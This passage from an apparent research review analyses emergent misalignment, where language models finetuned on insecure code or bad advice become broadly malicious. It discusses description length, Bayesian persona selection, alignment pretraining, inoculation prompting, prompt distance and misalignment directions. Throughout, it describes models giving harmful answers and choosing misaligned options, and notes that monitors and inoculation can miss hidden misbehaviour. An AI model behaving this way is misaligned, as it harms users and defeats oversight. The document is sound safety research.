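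## What the pretrained model already finds simple or likely

Flatness and sharpness describe the point where training stopped, but one can also try to predict the result of finetuning from the pretrained model. Pretraining makes some rules easier for a model to express than others, and during finetuning the model may learn the easiest rule that fits the data. In the model of Anguita and colleagues, for example, reusing a feature from pretraining usually carries a lower penalty than building a new one. Using this idea for prediction requires a measure of how easy a rule is, and researchers have taken one from information theory.

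### Description length

Suppose every rule has a binary code, and no code is the beginning of another. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains that at most 2^k rules can then have a code of k bits or fewer. The minimum description length principle is to choose the rule with the shortest code among those that fit the data. If we give each rule a prior probability of 2^(−length), a rule whose code is 10 bits shorter starts out about 1,000 times as probable.

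The length of a rule depends on the language used to write it. For a finetuned model, that language is the set of features it learned in pretraining. "Give harmful answers" would be a long rule if written in terms of letters and word positions, but it may be a short one for a model that already distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones.

Nobody can read such a code off the weights, so researchers measure how many bits it takes to send someone a feature's labels when both sides already have the model. The sender transmits the labels for a small first block of examples, and both sides train a classifier on them. The classifier's probabilities then serve to encode the next block, after which both sides retrain on everything sent so far. For yes-or-no labels, the total is

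L = n₁ + Σᵢ −log₂ p(labels of block i | classifier trained on the earlier blocks),

where n₁ is the size of the first block and the sum runs over the later ones. If the classifier masters one feature after ten examples and another after 500, the second costs hundreds of bits more, even if both end at 99% accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed the measure because it captures the effort needed to extract a feature as well as the accuracy reached.

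Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, used this measure to predict which of two features a finetuned model would rely on. In their datasets, a target feature always determined the right label, and a spurious feature usually appeared alongside it. They began with examples that had both features or neither, so either feature could predict the label. They then replaced between 0.1% and 50% of the data with counterexamples that had only the spurious feature, and looked for the lowest share of counterexamples at which the model classified almost everything correctly.

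In the first experiment, a small network learned from scratch on sequences of ten numbers, with the presence of the number 2 as the spurious feature. When the target feature was the presence of the number 1, which is just as easy to detect, the network needed only 0.1% counterexamples to learn the right rule. When the target feature was that the first and last numbers match, which had a description length about a thousand times that of the spurious feature, the network failed to learn the right rule even with a large share of counterexamples.

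They then finetuned pretrained language models to judge whether sentences were grammatical, using 20 pairs of features. In one pair, the target was whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature was whether the noun just before the verb is singular. The rank correlation between the ratio of description lengths (spurious divided by target) and the share of counterexamples needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. The easier the target was to extract relative to the spurious feature, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. When the target was easier to extract than the spurious feature, the models tended to use it even without counterexamples. For RoBERTa, the spurious feature's description length alone gave a correlation of −0.73, so dividing by the target's length barely strengthened the correlation.

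Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown the relationship to be causal. They computed their measure by finetuning all of the model's weights to detect each feature separately, so it is less of a forecast than it sounds. They found that the feature a model learns faster alone during finetuning is usually the one it prefers when finetuned with both available. As with efficiency, one has to name the candidate rules and have examples that tell them apart.

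*What they do when in doubt* (2020) uses description length to compare complete rules. It adds new examples to the training data, labels them first by one rule and then by the other, and compares the total description lengths. The learner is biased towards the rule that gives the shorter total. For the medical data, the added examples would be harmful financial advice under the general rule and sound financial advice under the narrow rule. But a chat model already assigns high probability to sound advice, so the narrow rule's total might be shorter for a reason unrelated to how the model generalises from medicine.

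A feature can also be easy to extract from a model that makes little use of it. Debiasing methods train a model not to rely on shortcuts, such as counting the words two sentences share, but *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) found that they made the shortcuts easier to extract. If safety training has a similar effect, a well-behaved chat model may clearly represent the difference between harmful and harmless answers, which would make a general rule about harm easy to learn in later finetuning.

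### Learning a feature before preferring it

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, examined how such preferences change with the amount of pretraining. They pretrained twelve copies of RoBERTa on 1 million to 1 billion words and compared them with the public version, which they estimate had seen about 30 billion. They finetuned each model on 20 ambiguous tasks, in which a linguistic feature and a surface feature both predicted the label perfectly. In one task, every positive training sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the". They then tested each model on sentences in which the two features disagreed, to see which rule it had learned.

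Control tasks that tested one feature at a time showed that most of the models represented both kinds of feature well, even after little pretraining. But on the ambiguous tasks, all the models pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly learned the surface rule. Only the public RoBERTa regularly learned the linguistic rule, and it still learned the surface rule much of the time. The models therefore needed far more pretraining to favor the linguistic features than to detect them.

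More pretraining also reduced the number of counterexamples needed to change a model's preference. Models pretrained on 1 billion words generally switched to the linguistic rule when between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training data contradicted the surface rule. Those pretrained on 10 or 100 million words switched between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on 1 million never fully switched. The preference also varied with the pair of features. Most models ignored sentence length, for instance, but strongly preferred a rule based on capital letters.

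These two studies are now mainly of historical interest, because their models were far smaller than current chatbots and their tasks were yes-or-no judgements about sentences. They don't establish that description length would predict whether a chatbot turns malicious, but they suggest that two models can represent the same distinctions and still generalise differently from the same data. That may be relevant to the insecure-code experiments of Schreiber and Goldstein, in which only two very large models reliably became misaligned. A preference for more abstract rules could grow with scale, but those two models differed from the others in many other ways too.

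### Prior odds and evidence

In the Bayesian version of the idea, each rule starts with a prior probability, which the data then raise or lower. For the general rule G, the narrow rule N and the data D,

P(G | D) / P(N | D) = [P(G) / P(N)] × [P(D | G) / P(D | N)].

The left side is the posterior odds, and the last factor is the likelihood ratio. If the narrow rule's loss is lower by δ nats per example, the likelihood ratio after n examples is exp(−nδ).

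Suppose the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 for the general rule, the dataset has 6,000 examples, and the narrow rule has an advantage of 0.001 nats per example, which means it assigns each complete answer a probability only 0.1% higher. The likelihood ratio is exp(−6), or about 1/403, which leaves odds of 2.5 to 1 for the general rule. With an advantage of 0.002 nats, the odds are 163 to 1 for the narrow rule. The odds are even at about 0.00115 nats. If the two rules fit equally well, the odds stay at 1,000 to 1 however many medical examples one adds.

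In the adapters that Soligo and colleagues trained, the narrow solution had a higher loss than the general one, so the likelihood and the prior would both favour the general rule. Their comparison of finished models can't show how much each contributed.

Their experiments with diluted data are harder to explain in this way. The model still became broadly misaligned when five in six answers were good advice from other domains. The rule "give bad advice in medicine only" predicts exactly which answers will be bad, so it gains 0.45 nats per example over the rule "give bad advice a sixth of the time, whatever the subject". After 16 examples, that would cancel prior odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the second rule. The rule "behave badly except in the domains with good advice" also fits the training data, since the good advice did not cover the open-ended questions used to test for misalignment.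 But it is more complicated than the narrow rule, and should have had lower prior odds.

### Whether gradient descent follows the posterior

The calculation assumes that finetuning learns each rule with roughly its posterior probability. Mingard and colleagues tested a version of this assumption in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained several standard networks on standard datasets with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a random batch of examples at each step. They estimated how often training ended at a given function after fitting the training data perfectly, and compared this with the function's Bayesian posterior probability. The two correlated well, and most training runs ended at one of a small set of functions with high posterior probability. They concluded that SGD behaves like a Bayesian learner to a first approximation, with smaller differences that depend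 on the optimiser.

This supports the idea that most of the inductive bias is already present before the optimiser starts. But the prior in those experiments came from randomly drawn network weights. Finetuning starts from one particular set of pretrained weights, so the same agreement may not hold there.

The theory also requires conditions that finetuning is unlikely to meet. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would draw weights from the posterior if its gradient noise were constant, equally strong in every direction and of the right overall strength. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that SGD with a constant learning rate moves to an optimum and then bounces around it, and that with suitable settings the weights it visits approximate samples from the posterior. But a finetuning run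 usually lowers its learning rate and stops after a few passes through the data. In the two-feature linear model, the noise also never pushes the weights along the line between the narrow and the general solution, because no training example produces a gradient in that direction.

Gradient descent can still give a Bayesian answer without sampling. Suppose the two weights in that model have independent normal priors centered on zero, with variances p₁ for the shared feature and p₂ for the domain feature. Once the medical answers are known exactly, the posterior average of the output outside medicine is p₁/(p₁ + a²p₂). Training reaches the same value when p₁ and p₂ are the features' strengths from pretraining. But this is an average over many solutions, each partly narrow and partly general, whereas odds of 1,000 to 1 are between two mutually exclusive rules. Which description suits a language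 model depends on whether its hypotheses are mixtures or exclusive rules.

### Personas as the hypotheses

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at the AI company Anthropic, propose that the hypotheses are characters. To predict text, a model has to represent the people who wrote it and the characters who appear in it. Marks et al. call these representations personas, and they view a chatbot's assistant as one more character, whose traits the model infers.

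According to the persona selection model, pretraining gives the language model a prior distribution over possible personas for the assistant. Each later training example, a prompt x with an answer y, raises the probability of the personas that would answer x with y and lowers the probability of the others. The result is still a distribution, so the prompt in each conversation can shift it further.

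On this account, insecure code and a wish to rule the world go together because a person who slips vulnerabilities into other people's code is more likely to be malicious, just as someone who uses outdated bird names is more likely to live in the nineteenth century. The general rule is easy to learn because the model already has a character who follows it. Few people in books or on the internet fit a narrow rule such as giving deadly medical advice while being otherwise kind and honest.

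A long run of insecure code can be strong evidence of malice, even if most people who write insecure code are merely careless. If a careless programmer leaves a vulnerability in half of all programs and a malicious one does so every time, the likelihood ratio after 20 insecure programs in a row is about a million to one in favour of the malicious programmer. By the same reasoning, finetuning on a dataset with secure code in half of its answers should produce a careless assistant more often than a malicious one.

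Without measuring the prior, however, one can easily find a persona that fits the result after seeing it. Marks and colleagues list malice, sabotage and sarcasm as hypotheses that insecure code would support, and these imply quite different behaviour on other questions. Putting training examples in the original model's prompt can give a prediction in advance, since it conditions the model without changing any weights. When Graham and colleagues tried this with five slanted economics answers, the shift was in the right direction but too small. Five examples are weaker evidence than 200, so the smaller shift doesn't count against the account.

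Marks and colleagues themselves consider it somewhat too strong to equate finetuning with conditioning. In one experiment they describe, a user's message offers the chatbot a pleasant task if a coin lands heads and a harmful one if it lands tails, then stops just before the outcome. Asked to continue the user's message, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, the model Anthropic had trained it from typically gave both outcomes about equal probability. If finetuning had only updated the model's picture of the assistant, the model should still have treated the coin as fair. They also cite work in which small models finetuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to learn the ability from scratch, which they could not have done just by selecting among existing personas.

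Evidence from GPT-4o's internals also supports the account. Wang and colleagues found that a feature active on quotations from morally questionable characters also controls the model's emergent misalignment. But a single malicious persona would be too simple an explanation, because Domingues and colleagues found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment misbehaved in very different ways.

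### Pretraining on well-behaved AI systems

If finetuning selects among personas, changing how often AI systems behave well in the pretraining text should change which persona it selects. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pretraining models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. One model received ordinary data, and another received data filtered with a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI. Two more received ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems made misaligned choices in one model's documents and aligned choices in the other's.

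The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. The researchers drew 2,671 scenarios from articles and podcasts and wrote the synthetic documents around them. They drew the other 1,503 from a textbook and held them back to see whether the effect would extend to new situations. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any finetuning.

| Pretraining data | Scenarios with matching documents | Held-back scenarios |
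|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues then trained all four models as chat assistants on the same set of more than two million conversations, and the change to the prior persisted. On the scenarios with matching documents, and with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained with added documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

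The documents about misaligned AI fit the Bayesian account less well. The model trained on them made more misaligned choices than the ordinary model before chat training, but fewer afterwards. The documents led to a more misaligned assistant only in some variants, in which they came late in training, though Marks and colleagues cite the study as showing that descriptions of malign AI lead to more malign assistants. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for later training to target. In terms of description length, the documents may have made misaligned behaviour more probable and also given the rule "avoid misaligned behaviour" a shorter description.

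The synthetic documents changed the pretrained models' choices most when they came near the end of training, whereas an ideal Bayesian learner would reach the same posterior in whatever order the evidence arrived. After chat training, models made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time if documents about aligned AI had been added only in the last 1% of pretraining, compared with 13.2% if the documents had been present throughout. Adding them only at the end used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens.

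The scores may also overstate how much the models' dispositions changed. The documents describe the same kind of dilemma as the test, including its held-back part, so a model could learn which option an AI picks in such stories without behaving differently in a long task. The researchers trained each model only once because of the cost, and they acknowledge that two-option questions are a simple test.

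The most relevant of these results for narrow finetuning is that alignment pretraining did not protect the models against emergent misalignment. A rough Bayesian calculation shows why this need not be surprising. If we treat the rates of aligned choices as prior probabilities, going from 55% to 91% raises the odds of an aligned assistant about eightfold. Six thousand harmful examples would cancel that increase if each one favoured a misaligned assistant by 0.00035 nats.

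The documents may also have had little effect on the odds that determine how far harmful behavior spreads. Training on harmful medical answers rules out the hypothesis that the assistant always behaves well, however probable it was at first. The spread then depends on the odds between an assistant that is harmful everywhere and one that is harmful only in medicine, and stories about well-behaved AI provide little evidence about those odds. Pretraining on stories about characters with a single, contained failing would be a more direct test.

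### Asking for the bad behaviour

Inoculation prompting adds a system prompt that requests the unwanted trait during training only, which changes the context of the training examples without changing the model's prior. In a toy experiment from *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. With the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the finetuned model wrote in capitals but still answered in English. The method also reduced emergent misalignment from narrow finetuning. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites a 75–90% reduction in emergent misalignment from reward hacking when a developer used the method in production RL.

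The persona account explains the effect through the likelihood ratio. Suppose a well-behaved assistant would give a harmful medical answer 1% of the time and a malicious one would do so 90% of the time. Each harmful training answer then multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 90. If the system prompt requests harmful answers and both assistants comply 90% of the time, the ratio is 1, and the answers are no evidence of the assistant's character. The same reasoning fits the original control, in which users asked for insecure code for teaching purposes.

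Tan and colleagues explain this more mechanically: the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model globally. In Ren and Sutherland's learning equation, an instruction that raises the probability of a harmful answer from 1% to 90% shrinks the gap left to correct from 0.99 to 0.1, which also shrinks the update's effect on every other prompt. The two explanations are hard to distinguish because both depend on how probable the answer is given the instruction.

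Another possibility is that the instruction works as a marker that the model learns to associate with the bad behaviour. The flamingo experiment supports this, because adding a meaningless phrase to the training prompts also kept general misalignment low when the phrase was absent. The other two explanations don't predict this result, since a meaningless phrase doesn't make harmful answers more expected or more excusable. However, those models still gave bad medical advice without the marker, whereas the model in the toy experiment stopped using Spanish. Asking for the trait seems to have an effect beyond that of a marker, although the two experiments used different models and traits.

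To the extent that the instruction is a marker, prompts that resemble it can still elicit the bad behaviour, as Dubiński and colleagues found with the teaching data. Inoculation prompting may therefore make a model look safer on standard questions than it is in use.

*Inoculation Adapters* replaces the instruction with a change to the weights, to avoid such hidden triggers. One adapter induces the unwanted trait and stays frozen while a second adapter learns from the data. Because the first already produces the trait, training pushes the second less toward it. The simplest version strongly suppressed the unwanted trait but retained less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did. Nadaf's method of blocking the general solution had a similar drawback.

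## Distance from the training data: where a learned behaviour spreads

Prior odds and description length concern which rule a model will learn, and give little indication of where the behaviour will appear. Even a broadly misaligned model misbehaves much more on some questions than on others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, by Yuchen Zhang and colleagues, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on insecure code averaged 99 out of 100 for harmlessness on the question about dinner guests, but 80 on how to make a quick buck.

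Some of this unevenness arises because some questions are closer to the training data than others, as the question about a quick buck is for a model trained on risky financial advice. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) therefore classifies each answer as inside or outside the training domain. Li and colleagues replace these two categories with a distance, which they compute from the original model before finetuning.

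### From activations to a forecast

Li and colleagues started with 2,000 real user prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They told a small model to be evil, ran it on these prompts, and kept the 822 prompts whose answers scored above 50 out of 100 for harm. This removed prompts that leave little room for a harmful answer.

They then ran the training prompts and the test prompts through the original model and recorded the activation h at the last token of each prompt, in a layer near the middle of the network. The average of h over the training prompts is the centroid μ. The distance of a test prompt is

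d = 1 − cos(h, μ) = 1 − h·μ / (‖h‖ ‖μ‖).

Li and colleagues finetuned six models of 14 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. A judge model scored each finetuned model's answers to the 822 prompts for harm. They sorted the prompts by distance from the training data, grouped them into bins of at most 20, and correlated the average harm in each bin with distance. The rank correlation was negative in all 12 settings and averaged −0.73, so closer prompts tended to receive more harmful answers. Before finetuning, the same models had an average correlation of −0.07, so they had little tendency to answer closer prompts more harmfully.

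The linear model gives a reason to expect this. After training on a single input u with target 1, starting from zero, its output on another input o is

cos(o, u) · ‖o‖ / ‖u‖.

In the linear model, the behaviour spreads in proportion to the cosine when inputs have equal length. In a real network, the spread depends on the tangent kernel, and activations in one layer are only a rough guide to it. We can use the distances to rank prompts, but not to forecast a rate of harmful answers, because their absolute values have no meaning. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, for example, the cosines lay between 0.95 and 0.99, which in the linear model would mean almost complete spread to every prompt.

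The centroid also depends only on the training prompts. Good and bad medical advice written for the same questions therefore have the same centroid and the same distances, although only the bad advice should make the model malicious. We can use the distance to predict where a behaviour will spread only if we already know what behaviour the answers teach.

### What flatters the figure

A correlation of −0.73 between bins is much weaker evidence about individual prompts. Suppose distance has a correlation of −0.22 with the harm scores of single prompts, and so explains 5% of their variance. Averaging 20 prompts cuts the variance of the unexplained part to a twentieth, and the correlation between bins becomes

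−0.22 / √(0.05 + 0.95/20) ≈ −0.72.

This assumes a linear relationship and independent noise, but it shows how forecasts that are weak for single prompts can produce a strong trend across bins. Li and colleagues binned their scores in the same way, so binning doesn't explain the contrast with the original models.

The correlation reported for each setting also comes from the layer where it is strongest, which a developer could not identify before finetuning. The relationship holds across many layers, so this choice probably inflates the correlation but does not create it. The type of distance matters more in one case, Gemma trained on insecure code. Its correlation changed sign when straight-line distance replaced the cosine, because straight-line distance mostly tracked the length of the activation vector.

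Open-endedness is a more serious confounder. A request for life advice leaves more room for a harmful answer than a request to translate a sentence. Li and colleagues had a model score how much freedom each prompt leaves, and found that more open-ended prompts lay closer to all three advice datasets. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts which leave more room for a coherent harmful answer have higher rates of misalignment after narrow finetuning. Open-endedness may therefore explain part of the correlation in the eight advice settings. The near-zero correlation before finetuning does not rule this out, because the model rarely gives harmful answers at that stage, even when the prompt leaves room for them. For insecure code, Li and colleagues found no strong relationship between open-endedness and distance, so the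 four code settings are better evidence for their account.

The harm scores are noisy too. On 200 answers, the rank correlation between the judge and human scores was 0.60, and two other judge models agreed with it about equally well. Random errors would weaken the measured correlation. A bias would be worse, such as a tendency to score advice as more harmful than other kinds of answer. The length of the test prompts may also matter, since *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that lengthening the standard test questions substantially changes the measured misalignment.

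### Small changes to a prompt

Li and colleagues made 200 versions of each of the eight standard questions by adding one or a few random tokens at the end. The meaning stayed almost the same, but the average harm of the answers varied by 51 to 74 points, depending on the model. If distance explains why a prompt elicits harm, it should also predict the effect of these small changes.

Some of that spread is probably chance. Each average comes from 30 answers. If single answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, the averages have a standard deviation of about 5.5 points. The highest and lowest of 200 such averages would then typically lie 30 points apart even if the added tokens had no effect.

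Distance hardly predicted which versions were worse. Its correlations with harm ranged from −0.12 to −0.06 for the added tokens and from −0.23 to +0.07 for 100 paraphrases of each question. Li and colleagues then fitted a direction v to the harm scores yᵢ of the finetuned model on the 822 prompts, by minimising

(1/n) Σᵢ ((xᵢ − μ)·v − yᵢ)² + α‖v‖²,

where xᵢ is the original model's activation averaged over its answer, and μ is now the average of such activations over the training data. The projection (x − μ)·v had correlations of 0.53 to 0.75 with harm for the added tokens and 0.33 to 0.42 for the paraphrases, again between bins. But fitting v requires harm scores from the finetuned model. A developer could use it to choose further tests for a model that already exists, but not to decide whether to train one.

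Zhang and colleagues fitted a similar predictor to individual prompts. They projected the original model's activations onto 150 random directions and used the squared projections to predict each question's harmlessness score after finetuning. In three combinations of model, training data and test set, the predictor explained roughly 20% to 50% of the variance in scores on held-out questions. Activations from the pretrained model, before any chat training, predicted the scores about as well as those from the chat model. This predictor also needs scores from the finetuned model, and it may partly be learning which questions tend to get harmful answers whatever the training data. On the two larger question sets, the pretrained model's harmlessness scores had an average correlation of about 0.3 with the scores after narrow finetuning.

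Nadaf ranked prompts without using any scores from a finetuned model. The method computes the first step Adam would take on the new dataset, then how much that step would raise the probability of a misaligned answer relative to an aligned one on each test prompt. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, these values correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual changes up to 375 training steps later.

However, much of the readings' predictive power came from how easily each prompt's answers change, whatever the dataset. The readings also worked for the educational version of the insecure code, and a first training step on harmless chat pointed towards misaligned answers slightly more than a first step on insecure code did. Like distance, the readings could help a tester decide which prompts to try first, but they are a poor way to tell a dangerous dataset from a safe one.

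### The form of the request

The medical, financial and sports datasets all consist of people asking for advice, and the original model places them close together. Insecure code lies much farther away. To test whether format matters apart from content, Li and colleagues rewrote insecure code as advice, and rewrote bad medical advice and a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences (which also causes emergent misalignment) as code. In one example, an exchange in which a chatbot says it likes out-of-tune recorder solos becomes a request for a function that returns the same sentence. Li and colleagues conclude that advice causes more misalignment than code with the same content, and report that changing the format lowered the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average.

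The content sometimes changed, though. In the example of insecure code rewritten as advice, the assistant also dismisses the safer pattern as needlessly fussy. The original code contained the flaw but no argument for it, and arguing a user out of a precaution may be stronger evidence of bad intent than the flaw alone.

Wang and colleagues explain the gap between advice and code differently. In their experiments, all the wrong-advice datasets caused about the same amount of misalignment, and more than insecure code did. They attribute this to how they generated the advice, not to anything about code. Their explanation does not easily account for the recorder example, because the same sentence appears in both versions.

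Askin and colleagues separated domain from task more systematically. They crossed three domains (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation), finetuned a model on harmful answers from each of the 12 combinations, and tested each model on all 12. Misalignment usually spread most to prompts with the same task, and the domain made less difference. It also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because answers in both can tell the user what to do.

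The researchers found the same pattern in a small model trained from scratch on artificial sequences, where a "misaligned" answer used the second of two valid ways to do a task. Misbehaviour spread far across domains when the task stayed the same, but it spread much less when the task changed, even between similar domains. Nothing in the sequences was harmful, so the stronger effect of task than of domain doesn't depend on a concept of evil.

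These results may explain why Li and colleagues got a usable distance from the last token of the prompt. At that point the model is about to begin its answer, so the activation should reflect what kind of answer the prompt calls for. Zhang and colleagues found that the more a test prompt's activation overlapped with those of the training prompts before finetuning, the more similarly finetuning shifted them. In a middle layer, the overlap explained 84% of the variation in the similarity of the shifts when they used the last token, compared with 25% when they averaged over the whole prompt. But a model's activations can shift similarly on two prompts without both answers becoming harmful.

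### What a shared opening might carry

Chat software usually places the same text before every user's message, whatever its subject, such as a default system prompt and markers for the start of a turn. According to the piggyback hypothesis, this shared prefix carries the trained behaviour from one domain to another. Finetuning on medical questions also changes how the model processes the prefix, and the model's later computations draw on the prefix in every conversation. A question about dinner guests can then trigger part of what the model learned from medical questions.

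In the linear model, the prefix is one more shared feature, so the hypothesis predicts that changing the prefix at test time should reduce misbehaviour and restoring the training prefix should bring it back. In the flamingo experiment, where the prefix was an odd system prompt, general misalignment followed this pattern. This support is indirect, because finetuning may tie more of the learned behaviour to an unusual phrase than to a default prefix that the model has already seen in many harmless conversations.

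A prefix that is the same in every prompt also can't explain why some prompts elicit much more harm than others. Askin and colleagues' questions differed by task, even though a chat model reads all of them in the same wrapper. The prefix could raise misbehaviour in general, while the requests' similarity to the training data determines where it rises most. One could vary the prefix and the distance independently and measure how much harm each accounts for.

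### One misalignment direction or several

Li and colleagues also use their results to challenge the idea that all emergently misaligned models change in the same way. Support for this idea comes from *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Soligo and colleagues subtracted a model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. The resulting directions for models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8 with one another. The group's later paper, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, also reports that different finetunes converge on one representation of general misalignment.

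The first study used datasets of the three kinds of advice. Li and colleagues extracted directions from models trained on a wider range of data.

| Training data of the two models | Base model | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.80 |
| Medical and financial advice | Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.77 |
| Medical advice and the same advice as code | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.46 |
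| Financial advice and insecure code | Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.18 |
| Medical advice and insecure code | Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.04 |
| Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | Qwen2.5-32B | −0.12 |

Rewriting the medical advice as code lowered the cosine to 0.46. So a misalignment direction partly reflects the form of the training data, and a high cosine between two advice models may be partly due to their training data having the same form.

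The researchers removed a direction v from the activations of the Olmo model trained on medical advice. They scaled v to length one and replaced each activation h with h − (h·v)v. The model gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time before the ablation. The rate fell to 1.30% when they removed the model's own direction, but rose to 15.28% when they instead removed the insecure-code model's direction.

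This is good evidence that a direction from one model can be useless or even harmful as a repair for another, but weaker evidence about why. Removing a direction whose cosine with the medical direction is c leaves a share 1 − c² of the medical component, which is over 99% for c = −0.04. The rise must therefore come from something else that the insecure-code direction carries in the medical model. Li and colleagues don't report results for a random direction, which would be the natural control for this test. When *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested directions from insecure-code models in four families, control directions confirmed that the effect was specific in only three.

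Other studies support convergence among the advice models. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one each on medical, financial and sports advice. For each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, by how far each head pushed the original model towards misalignment. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three models, whereas unrelated rankings would almost never share even one. Restoring the original output of each model's top five heads reduced misaligned answers from 39% to 23% for medicine, from 51% to 13% for finance and from 42% to 11% for sports, while restoring random heads had little effect on average. These rates come from only nine questions, and the study included no model trained on code.

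Measurements on models before finetuning suggest that code belongs with the other domains. Nadaf extracted directions in four domains, including code, by contrasting reckless with cautious speakers. These directions overlapped substantially across domains, averaging 0.51 on a scale where 1 means identical and random directions would score 0.0008. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also finds that insecure code and toxic text differ from their harmless counterparts along similar directions in an aligned model. A model may therefore have one general distinction between reckless and careful speakers. Training on advice may change it strongly, while training on code may change it less, or change many other things too. That would reconcile the two sets of results, though nobody has yet shown it in a single model. A monitor built from advice-trained models could miss misalignment that comes from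 code.

### Comparison with evil prompts

Li and colleagues give another argument against describing emergent misalignment as a switch to an evil persona. They compared four models finetuned on insecure code with the original models, which they prompted with either an instruction to be evil or eight examples of evil answers. On the unfiltered 2,000 prompts, the correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.75 for the finetuned models, −0.08 for the original models with the evil instruction and +0.43 with the examples.

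The correlation averaged −0.08, but it varied widely between models. With the evil instruction, it was −0.66 for Olmo (about the same as after finetuning) and +0.69 for Gemma. Li and colleagues also seem to have measured distance from the insecure code in all three conditions. There is no reason why that distance should matter for a model that has seen only eight evil answers. Distance from those eight answers would be a fairer test.

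The comparison is evidence against the simplest version of the persona account, in which finetuning installs one evil character that behaves the same everywhere. It is weaker evidence against the persona selection model, in which the prompt also affects which character the model adopts. A prompt that resembles the training data could make a malicious character more likely, which would produce the same correlation with distance.

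### How much the behaviour spreads

Distance only ranks prompts, so predicting the overall level of misbehaviour requires something else. Zhang and colleagues found that, in most of their experiments, misalignment rose roughly with the logarithm of the reduction in training loss, so a model that had learned the narrow data better was also more misaligned elsewhere. A dataset can look safer just because the learning rate was too low, so it is risky to compare two datasets without checking how well each model learned its own.

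They also looked for exceptions among the 29 learning schedules, meaning runs with a lower loss than another run but better alignment. All the schedules were for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and risky financial advice. With 24 test questions, the largest such advantage in alignment was 16 to 17 points out of 100, which looks like a safer solution. On a different set of 320 questions about harmful behaviour, it was only about 2 points, and within that set it shrank steadily as they added questions. The apparent exceptions were therefore mostly noise. Soligo and colleagues likewise had difficulty reaching a narrow solution without a penalty, although results from a single model and dataset can't rule out a better solution elsewhere.

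Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a more exact relationship by comparing rates of bad behaviour directly. If p is the rate of unsafe answers in the training domain and q the rate in another domain, then approximately

Φ⁻¹(q) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve. For illustration, take α = −0.8 and β = 0.6. As the rate in the training domain rises from 10% to 50% and then 90%, the rate in the other domain rises from 6% to 21% and then 49%.

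Mukherjee and colleagues finetuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe or sycophantic answers, using many settings for the learning rate, weight decay, adapter rank and amount of data. For each pair of domains, nearly all the results lay close to one line. For example, the line from medical to do-it-yourself advice explained 97% of the variance in the transformed rates. Changing the settings mostly moved a model along the line, so settings that reduced spread also weakened the trained behaviour.

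The lines do less well at predicting a new model. Lines fitted to four models explained a median of 67% of the variance in the fifth model's results for unsafe answers and 94% for sycophancy. OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16 from sports to medical advice, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models. The test domains for unsafe answers, such as cooking and cybersecurity, also involved advice, so the lines may not hold for questions as remote as the one about dinner guests.

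The choice of layers to train did change the slope. When the researchers trained only three consecutive layers, unsafe behaviour spread less when those were the last three than when they were the first three. The slope from medical to do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. Among models that had learned the medical behaviour well, those trained in their last layers gave fewer unsafe answers on other topics at the same rate of unsafe medical answers. Sycophancy spread almost completely whichever layers the researchers trained. The cause is unclear, since adding a steering vector at different depths did not reproduce the pattern.

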